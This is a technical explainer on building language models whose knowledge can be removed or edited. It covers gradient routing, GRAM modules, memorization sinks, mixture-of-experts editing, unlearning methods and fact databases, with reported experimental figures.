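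Information about a removed concept can also affect the output because the concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, where attention passes information between words. Suppose a developer removes a gender concept at the output to stop the model from choosing different adjectives for men and women. Earlier layers can still use gender to set how active the concepts for "ambitious" or "caring" should be. Guide Labs acknowledges that it doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable, and promises only an account of how the final concepts add up to a prediction. Steering from an earlier layer affects more of the computation, but the exact arithmetic then no longer predicts the result.

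The fixed list also limits which edits are possible. Guide Labs describes its concepts as mostly topics of passages, which are much broader than facts. Adjusting a concept for technology companies could make the model write more or less about Apple, but it wouldn't change the CEO the model names from Tim Cook to John Ternus. The company calls the fixed list a first version and expects later ones to grow and adapt. But if every fact had its own concept, the list would have to grow with everything the model knows, and the concept layer would no longer shrink to a negligible share of the model as the model gets larger.

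## Reserving removable parts for chosen knowledge

Guide Labs used labels to tie vectors to concepts, but other parts of Steerling-8B can carry the same information. Labels can also control where a model stores what it learns. If nearly all of a model's knowledge of virology is in one block of weights, a developer can remove that knowledge by deleting the block. The developer has to choose the subject before training, so this method suits planned removals of whole fields better than corrections such as updating the name of a chief executive.

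### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each weight changes after a prediction according to its gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text's label. The mask is 1 where an update should go through and 0 where it should be blocked. The model still uses the whole network to make the prediction.

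Suppose a model has a general block and a block reserved for virology, each represented by a single number, g and r. The model's output on a virology question is g + r, and the correct output is 1. Each training step adds half the remaining error to every number the mask allows to change.

| Step | Error before the step | g afterwards | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| Virology batch with a label | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
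| Virology batch without a label | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The label makes the mask protect g, so only r changes. The next batch is unlabelled, so both numbers change, but r already supplies half of the answer, which leaves less error for g to correct. The output is now 1, and more virology text changes neither number. Deleting r leaves an output of 0.25.

The usual alternative is data filtering, which removes text about the subject before training. In this example, a filter would discard the labelled batch, but the unlabelled batch would raise g to 0.5, a second unlabelled batch would raise it to 0.75, and further batches would bring it closer to 1. Routing, by contrast, can still steer some of what the model learns from text a filter misses into a removable part.

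Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing a limited set of text creates units that are useful for a broader subject. Those units then help predict related text that nobody routed. This reduces the error, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing. The example above probably understates the effect, because in a real network the reserved units can also become better at detecting the subject.

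The first test of routing used images of handwritten digits, which a small network compressed into a code of 32 numbers and then redrew. Training on digits 0 to 4 could change only the first half of the code, and training on digits 5 to 9 only the second half. A separate decoder given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" describes a language model with 303 million parameters in which a single word, "California", was routed to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had not been routed. This is good evidence that the reserved part takes in more than the labelled examples. It also shows that the boundary of an edit can be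 hard to choose, since a developer who wanted to remove only the model's knowledge of California would weaken its knowledge of Oregon too.

They also compared routing with filtering on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. Filtering was more robust when every such story had a label. When some labels were missing, routing removed more, but the model got worse at the other stories.

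That side effect was severe in a larger test, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a few reserved neurons in the early layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The edit had almost no locality until they trained the model a little more on web pages. They then tried to bring the virology knowledge back, and afterward the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web pages.

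### Neurons for repeated text

Deleting a reserved block can damage everything else because the rest of the network trained with that block switched on. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found this in *Memorization Sinks* when they tried to make memorized text removable. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. The repeated stories could update only the reserved neurons, and the stories that appeared once could update only the general neurons.

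The general neurons learned less than in ordinary training because they gained nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons also hurt the model's predictions on new stories, and the damage increased as training went on. The general neurons had adjusted to the output of the reserved ones, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation, so storing something in a known place is not enough to make it safe to delete.

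Their solution lets 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer learn from everything and sets aside the rest as a pool of "sinks". Each story has an identification number that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the story appears. Because the combination changes from story to story, the shared neurons can't come to rely on any particular sink.

The shared neurons also learn from a repeated story, so they could still memorize it. Ghosal and colleagues argue that training on other text keeps overwriting the details specific to one story, while reinforcing what many stories have in common. A sink is active for fewer stories, so less of what it learns is overwritten, and the details accumulate there.

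An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When the researchers dropped the sinks from their model, its loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so much of the memorization was gone, but not all. On new stories, the model did about as well as an ordinary one and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

They repeated the test on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using mostly web text. Dropping the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. In the smaller experiments, general performance suffered more in smaller models, which suggests that extra capacity helps. The method needs to recognize each repetition of a text. It tolerated wrong identification numbers for 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well at 50%.

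### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, which deals with co-adaptation by training the model to work without the reserved part. The method treats text in three ways.

| Text | Reserved weights during the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved only |
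| Labelled as something else | Off | General only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which still allowed the routed text to change the weights that carry those outputs onward. Shilov and colleagues prevent those changes by blocking the updates to the weights themselves.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They labelled each article with a single topic from Wikipedia's own classifier, so an article on a disease could contain a lot of biology but count as medicine. They assigned only a tenth of the other articles to the second row of the table and treated the rest as unlabelled.

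For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At the end of training, the masked model was worse at biology than either of them. On the related subjects, its loss was lower than the strict-filter model's but higher than the weak-filter model's.

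The masked model was also slightly worse than an ordinary model on general subjects such as history and geography, about as if it had been trained with 5% less computation. The filtered models were slightly better than the ordinary one on these subjects, because they trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. A model that is worse at everything would also be worse at biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal general loss throughout training. The masked model still had the highest loss on biology. The researchers also corrected for the possibility that deletion had only made biological words less likely in every context, which would raise the loss without removing much knowledge.

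When retrained on biology, the masked model relearned the subject about as slowly as the filtered models learned it. A model that had learned everything and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed about a seventh as much retraining to recover. When the researchers adjusted for the masked model's slightly worse general loss, its recovery eventually followed the same course as a weakly filtered model's. Deletion therefore removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as weak filtering did, and far more thoroughly than unlearning.

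Researchers measured absorption by training models on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would leak 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

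That trend is promising, but all these models are tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share so few words. The researchers also looked for absorption in the gradients. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did. The general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in the general weights.

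### GRAM's modules

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several fields at once. They wanted one model that could include virology for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each field. The layer's output is

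core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input, E₁ is the module for the first field, and m₁ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Ablating a module means setting its m to 0 in every layer.

| Batch | Modules switched on | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most of the time | None | Core |
| General text, the rest of the time | One chosen at random | Core and that module |
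| Virology, part of the time | Virology | Virology module, with the core frozen |
| Virology, the rest of the time | Virology | Virology module and core |

The core includes attention and every other shared weight. In the main experiment, a random module was active for 20% of general batches, and the core stayed frozen for half of the specialist batches. The core still learns directly from half of the virology batches, so GRAM doesn't fully isolate a field's knowledge.

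### Measuring a removal in units of computation

A given drop in loss takes far more training late in a run than early on, so differences in loss are hard to compare between subjects or model sizes. Roland and colleagues convert them into computation. They train an ordinary baseline of the same size on all the text and record its loss on each subject as it learns. If L⁻¹ gives the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a certain loss, then

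compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 4,000 steps, its ratio for virology is 0.4. The ratio should be near 1 for retained subjects and as low as possible for removed ones. Much of what makes a virology paper predictable is ordinary scientific English, so a ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that the model kept 40% of its virology facts.

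The ratio also shows the effect of mixing training rules. In a small model, freezing the core for every specialist batch gave ratios of 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. Never freezing the core raised the ratios to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model improved on the topics it was supposed to lose as well as those it was supposed to keep.

Turning on random modules during general training protects against co-adaptation. Without this, the core's ratio on general text was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on having one, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off.

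### Children's stories and specialist papers

The small model had 26 million parameters and trained on two million stories about 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained separate models on filtered data. They also tried LoRA, which adds small weight matrices for each topic to a model already trained on general text. Their third comparison was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

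| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after a recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 scored by the model trained on filtered data, which had never seen those topics. The removal may look weak because most of a children's story is predictable without knowing its topic. The difference is clearer in the samples. Given an opening about a strange whirring sound outside a house, the model continued with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

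A more realistic model had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It also trained on 40 million tokens from each of four specialist fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module had about 49 million parameters.

GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of filtering on general text, retained fields and removed fields. They needed the computation of one training run, while filtering needed five runs to produce five versions of the model. MaxEnt seemed to remove knowledge well at first, but the recovery test reversed most of the removal. Roland and colleagues also turned a module up gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number increased, performance in the module's field rose steadily and performance on general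 text didn't change.

These tests measure locality only as a single average over web pages, code and papers, which could hide damage to a small neighbouring subject such as immunology. Shilov and colleagues' separate test on medicine and chemistry was more informative about this kind of damage.

### Where GRAM does better than LoRA

LoRA is simpler and worked about as well with complete labels and one field switched on at a time, so the main reasons to use routing come from other situations, such as combining fields. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as it was with the virology module alone. With all four LoRA add-ons active, performance fell in every category. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 versions of the model from one training run. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why GRAM combines fields better than LoRA, especially since GRAM had never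 trained with all four modules on.

The other situation is missing labels, which the researchers tested by hiding half of the labels for models with 400 million parameters. GRAM processed the unlabelled text with every module on and updated all the weights, while filtering and LoRA treated it as general text.

| Method with half of the labels missing | General text | Removed fields |
|---|---|---|
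| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The large difference in the last column is what absorption would produce. But to get it, the researchers had to change the design, mainly by shrinking each module from 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP layer to 1.25% of its parameters. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual passages, such as a virology method described in a paper about something else, and a module may absorb those passages least. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

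GRAM's modules hold whole fields of knowledge, so removing one can't delete just a single fact. According to Roland and colleagues, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to memorization sinks by the same researchers, isolates large numbers of individual facts, but only at one model size.

### Seven sizes

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters and with 2 and 5 billion. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, to which the specialist fields always added 1%. In each model, they kept virology and removed the other three fields.

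As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed fields fell, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed near 1. The gap between having a module on and off therefore widened, relative to a baseline of the same size. Filtering and LoRA showed the same trend. But Roland and colleagues add that larger models were still better at the removed fields than smaller ones in absolute terms.

Both statements can be true because the baseline improves too. The largest baseline used about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Even if removal set the largest model back to the level its baseline reached after 1% of training, reaching that level would have taken about 100 times as much computation as the smallest model's entire run.

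The relative gap measures how much a developer removes by switching a module off, and it seems to improve with model size. If the aim is to keep a model below the point where it could help someone build a weapon, the absolute level matters, and it gets worse as models grow.

According to the researchers, the gap widens because small models improve in every field mainly by learning general language, which they can pick up from any text. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from learning the field itself, so a model that was never trained on the field falls further behind. This explanation would apply to any method that keeps the specialist text away from the core. The widening gap contrasts with the mixed results for unlearning in ordinary models.

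Independent work on filtering supports this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

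The results from GRAM's largest models call for some caution because Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. In the smaller models, updates from general text had leaked into the modules, and the researchers had compensated by training on more specialist text. At 5 billion parameters, the largest size, they fixed the leak by changing how they added up gradients, but they kept the extra specialist text, which made the model's virology score too high. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, the fix changed the ratio on removed fields only from 0.70 to 0.69, so the trend for removal probably holds.

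The recovery tests also looked better in larger models, but partly because of the test design. The researchers used the same amount of text to restore knowledge of a field at every model size, and that text was a smaller share of what the larger models would otherwise have learned from.

### What the tests leave open

All of GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same work, acknowledges that nobody has tested performance on real tasks. A model that predicts virology papers badly might still answer some dangerous questions well.

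Rathi and Radford's results make this less worrying for filtering. After further training to answer questions, their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in scores on other subjects. GRAM's losses are close to those of filtering, so removing its modules might produce similar exam results, but that is an inference from loss.

Roland and colleagues also stopped before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage updates a model on many kinds of requests and could strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules. Filtered models don't face quite the same problem, because they have no modules for the core to start depending on. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method later in training.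 They put removable add-ons into pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, and deleting the add-ons removed most or all of an unwanted behaviour. They didn't test whether modules from pretraining survive later training.

Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate from general skill. Much of what it takes to work with a dangerous virus is ordinary cell biology, which a useful model needs. Deleting the virology module won't remove that knowledge if it is stored in the core, and will harm the model's ordinary biology if it is stored in the module. Cloud and colleagues accept that no method avoids this trade-off, though they expect routing to handle it more efficiently than a filter, which can only keep or discard text. That is plausible, but the GRAM experiments didn't test the hard cases, because the fields they used were easy to define by source.

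A capable model might also work out the knowledge it lacks. In a forum discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and derive missing knowledge. One reply was that filtering has the same weakness, that a developer can watch for users who feed a model large amounts of virology, and that deriving the knowledge at least takes more computation. This is a reasonable defence for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is much weaker for one whose weights anyone can download, because nobody is watching what users feed it and the extra computation will matter less as models get better at reasoning.

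## Mixture-of-experts models as editable modules

Roland and colleagues had to add modules to an ordinary transformer and train it to keep each field in its own module. Many large language models are already divided into parts. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If one expert held the model's knowledge of virology and another its knowledge of French, a developer could delete or rewrite either one without changing the other.

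### How routing works

Each layer has a router, which stores a vector eₙ for every expert n. When a token's vector x arrives, the router gives each expert a score,

sₙ = eₙ · x

and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. It turns those scores into weights gₙ that add up to 1, each proportional to exp(sₙ). The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

v = Σ gₙEₙ(x)

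Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. Only the two highest-scoring experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

Developers use this design because it lets a model have many parameters while doing little computation for each token. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. The model uses only 25 billion of them for each token, choosing 8 of 128 experts in each layer.

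Nothing in the design makes experts divide the work by subject. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a balancing penalty keeps all the experts in use. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out that developers usually compute this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which spreads each document's tokens across many experts. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that an ordinary model used for them, they got groups such as prepositions and definite articles. Deleting an expert that specializes in prepositions would make the model worse at text on every subject.

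It is easy to run together three claims about experts that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Experts specialize | The router sends certain kinds of text mainly to certain experts |
| Experts can be removed | Without them, the model loses one ability and little else |
| Experts can be edited | Changing their weights changes the chosen behaviour and little else |

### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

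Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that they do, but that individual neurons specialize more clearly. In six models, they scored each neuron by how much it contributed to its layer's output, accounting for the expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected from random selection.

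On average, 13 to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for only one kind of text, and together these experts held 66 to 83% of those neurons. The router also favoured these experts for that kind of text. But they also contained neurons for other subjects, so deleting a whole expert would remove some of those too.

The neurons selected depend on the task's format as well as its subject. Those selected using multiple-choice questions overlapped by only about 35% with those selected using open-ended tasks on the same subject. A developer who used exam questions to find a model's medical neurons might miss many of the ones it uses to write about medicine.

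### Removing experts from Command A+

Routing shows which experts process a text, but not whether the model depends on them. To test the second claim in the table, Salomone and colleagues switched off experts in six families, for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family contained the 16 experts that handled the most disproportionate share of that kind of text. The researchers fixed the families and their expected roles before switching any experts off.

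A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. First, removing it had to do more damage to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts, measured as the average of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations. Second, the damage to any other language (or, for a skill family, any other skill) could be at most a third of the damage to its own. The table gives the increases in loss, in nats. The languages were tested on Wikipedia articles.

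| Family removed | Damage to its own text | Random-expert threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | | |

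Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures. Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, using the least favourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals, and only Arabic passed. Even under the first rule, small changes in the figures could change the count, because Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009.

The Spanish family looked clearly selective on a set of translated passages but reached the limit on Wikipedia. The result for mathematics depended on the metric. The mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, but removing it cut accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test (four of its 25 questions) and by 11 points on a general one. Removing the code family didn't change the model's score on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats.

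Even the Arabic family is a module only in a limited sense. Removing it raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats, which makes English perplexity about 54% higher. The damage to Arabic was much greater, but this would still be a serious side effect for an edit. Part of it may come from losing an eighth of the experts in each layer, regardless of which experts they are.

The method may also understate how modular the model is. The paper identifies experts by number alone, which suggests that the researchers switched off the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so choosing experts separately in each layer might give cleaner families. The researchers also confirmed that their method finds the known separation between languages and tasks in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. But their result for that model compares which experts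 the router tends to select, not the effects of removing experts.

### Making experts work in groups

In EMO, Wang and colleagues changed training so that all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. EMO averages the router's probabilities over the document's tokens and takes the d experts with the highest averages as the pool, so no one has to label the documents. The router then selects each token's experts from that pool. With a pool of 32, an article about cooking uses the same 32 experts in a layer throughout, while an article about football can use a different 32.

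The researchers varied the pool size d at random from document to document because a model trained with a single size worked poorly at other sizes. They also computed the balancing penalty over many more documents at once, which spreads work among the experts overall without scattering each document across all of them.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. The baseline was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and data. With all experts available, EMO scored within two points of the baseline on each of five groups of benchmarks, though it was behind on four.

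When the researchers kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, EMO lost about 1 point on subject tests and the baseline lost about 10. With an eighth of the experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the baseline about 15. EMO's experts also grouped tokens by topic, such as health or US politics, instead of by part of speech.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the constraint has to apply throughout training. They took the ordinary model after 1 trillion tokens and imposed the constraint only in the last 50 billion. The table gives MMLU scores.

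| Experts kept, out of 128 | Constraint throughout (%) | Constraint in the last 50 billion tokens only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late version lost 3.5 points with 32 experts, compared with 1.4 with full training and roughly 10 with no constraint. Less than 5% of training therefore gave much of the benefit, which is encouraging for developers who already have an ordinary model.

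These results show that a small group of experts can handle a subject, but to remove the subject, a developer would need to know that the remaining experts can't handle it. If several groups have learned the same biology, deleting the one the router usually selects might leave most of that knowledge in the model. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, switching off groups for gambling or biomedical knowledge.

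The EMO paper tests one kind of edit, fine-tuning a group of 32 experts separately and putting it back into the full model. The full model then did better than before, though not as well as the group on its own. EMO was trained at only one size, so it isn't known whether the grouping gets cleaner or weaker in larger models.

### Experts trained apart

Experts can also be trained separately. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They trained each new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original model's MLPs. Then they merged everything into one model with five experts per layer and trained only the router, on 5% of the instruction data.

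A developer can upgrade one domain by retraining its expert and the router. Replacing an older code expert with a newer one raised the merged model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than 0.5 points. Compared with full retraining, this approach avoids more training as the number of domains grows. Adding four domains one at a time by full retraining takes ten domain runs (one, then two, then three, then four). Training separate experts takes only four, although each run uses somewhat more compute because the model contains a second expert.

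Separate training also protects safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code usually comes after safety training and can erode its effects, because that stage contains no safety examples. The merged model scored 94.0 on safety, compared with 92.8 for a model retrained on all the domains together and 90.4 for one whose retraining also included an earlier stage on large specialist datasets. The advantage is small, and the model with the longer retraining scored higher overall than the merged model (50.5 against 49.1).

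Morrison and colleagues also tested the model as they added each expert, which shows roughly what removing one would do. Without the safety expert, the model scored 74.9 on safety instead of 94.0, while its mathematics, code and tool use scores were all within two points of their final values. This is better evidence that experts can be removed than anything from Command A+, but the training had kept these experts apart from the start.

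Even so, the experts are not fully separate. Training only the new expert's weights worked in earlier research on pretraining but failed here.

| Training stage | Shared layers that also had to change |
|---|---|
| Further pretraining on specialist text | None |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | The input embeddings and the output matrix |
| Reinforcement learning | All of them, including attention |

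The tool-use expert couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a function call when the embeddings and output matrix were frozen, and it scored 20.3 instead of 46.4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress when the shared layers were frozen. The researchers therefore let each expert's training change its own copy of these layers and averaged the copies when they merged the model. As a result, replacing one expert can slightly change layers that all the others use. Merging also lowered the original assistant's chat score from 48.9 to 38.7.

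### Editing facts inside experts

Experts don't have to be removable for a developer to edit the facts in them. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, adapted ROME-style editing to mixture-of-experts models by changing all the experts that a fact uses in a few layers. Each expert n computes its own key kₙ. Leaving aside any correction for common coefficients, the overlap between an edited fact and another fact becomes

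Σ gₙg′ₙ(kₙ · k′ₙ)

where g and g′ are the two facts' routing weights. Only experts that both facts use contribute. If routers picked 8 of 128 experts at random, about 59% of pairs of facts would share no expert in a given layer, so an edit to one couldn't directly change the other there. Real routers send similar tokens to similar experts, however, so the related facts that most need protection are also the most likely to share experts.

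An edit can also change which experts run in later layers, because it alters the vector that those layers' routers use to compute scores. If a router selects eight experts and the eighth leads the ninth by 0.02, a shift of 0.03 can swap them, even though nobody edited either expert or the router. To limit these routing changes, Gu and colleagues restrict each expert's change to directions that the facts to be preserved hardly use, as AlphaEdit does.

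They applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50. The table below shows routing similarity, which is the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either time. The measurements cover layers 11 to 20 and use facts that the edits should not have changed.

| Method | Routing similarity (%) | Efficacy (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Locality (%) |
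|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 25 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 49 | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 |
| UnKE, an editor for dense models | 50 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| MoEEdit | 87 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |

A similarity of 87% means about 7.4 of the 8 experts stayed the same, and 25% means about 3.2 did. Stable routing probably helps locality but doesn't determine it, because UnKE and limited fine-tuning had nearly the same routing similarity but very different locality. Without the restriction on directions, MoEEdit's similarity fell to 74%, still well above the other methods, so the restriction explains only part of its stability.

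Results from other groups' tests of MoEEdit varied more. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) found that MoEEdit's edits carried over to 86.5% of rephrasings on the same model, 78.6% on a model with 256 experts per layer, and only 38.8% on GPT-OSS-20B. The paper's own editor was up to six times as fast as MoEEdit but did slightly worse in most tests. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested MoEEdit on a model that also has a lookup memory. Efficacy was 99.1%, but locality fell from 86.8% to 63.5%.

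These tests measure generalization only on rephrasings, so they don't show whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. They also don't include a comparison with the same edits in a dense model of equal ability. The results show that facts in a mixture-of-experts model can be edited, but not that having experts makes editing more precise.

### Unlearning when the router can change course

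Changes in routing can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. *SEUF* (2024) found that unlearning tends to shift tokens away from the experts that hold the unwanted knowledge. The model then does badly on the targeted questions even though those experts still contain the answers. Unlearning also damages the experts that receive the diverted tokens, which harms other abilities. *SEUF* reports that tokens shift even when the routers are frozen, because edits in earlier layers change the inputs to later routers.

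Protecting other knowledge is harder too. Unlearning methods usually limit the damage by also training on ordinary text, but *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary text may use different experts. This training then may not protect the experts that unlearning changes.

REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), instead moves the unwanted knowledge of a finished model into new experts. It adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. Further training then restricts updates by label, as in the previous section, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones. Finally, REX deletes the new experts and applies RMU, an existing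 unlearning method, to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives 25%.

| Version | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio after further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| REX, new experts kept | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 |
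| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 |

Deleting the new experts removed most of the hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning restored much less of it than it did after RMU alone. Deleting them also lowered the MMLU score, and most of the drop came from biology and health questions.

Deletion accounted for less of the drop in WMDP-Bio score on another model, Intern-S2. It lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of random original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge, but much of it remained elsewhere in the model. Further fine-tuning raised the score to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues had excluded life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so deliberately training the model on biology might restore more of the knowledge.

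## Keeping facts outside the weights

An editor still has to change weights to change a fact in a mixture-of-experts model. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to keep facts out of the weights. The model learns during pretraining to look facts up in a database, so an editor can correct a fact by changing its entry. Memorization sinks also separate facts from general ability, but they keep the facts inside the network, in removable neurons.

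### One fact from text to answer

Each database entry has the form (entity, relation) → value. To build the database, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark such facts in a small set of documents and discarded the least reliable marks. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to mark the rest of their training data, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million entries.

Their own example is Napoleon's date of birth. The table follows Apple's chief executive through the same steps, with invented entries.

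| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original text | Apple's chief executive is Tim Cook. |
| Training text | Apple's chief executive is (Apple, Chief Executive → Tim Cook) Tim Cook. |
| Database entry | (Apple, Chief Executive) → Tim Cook |
| Entry after an edit | (Apple, Chief Executive) → John Ternus |
| Answer after the edit | Apple's chief executive is John Ternus. |

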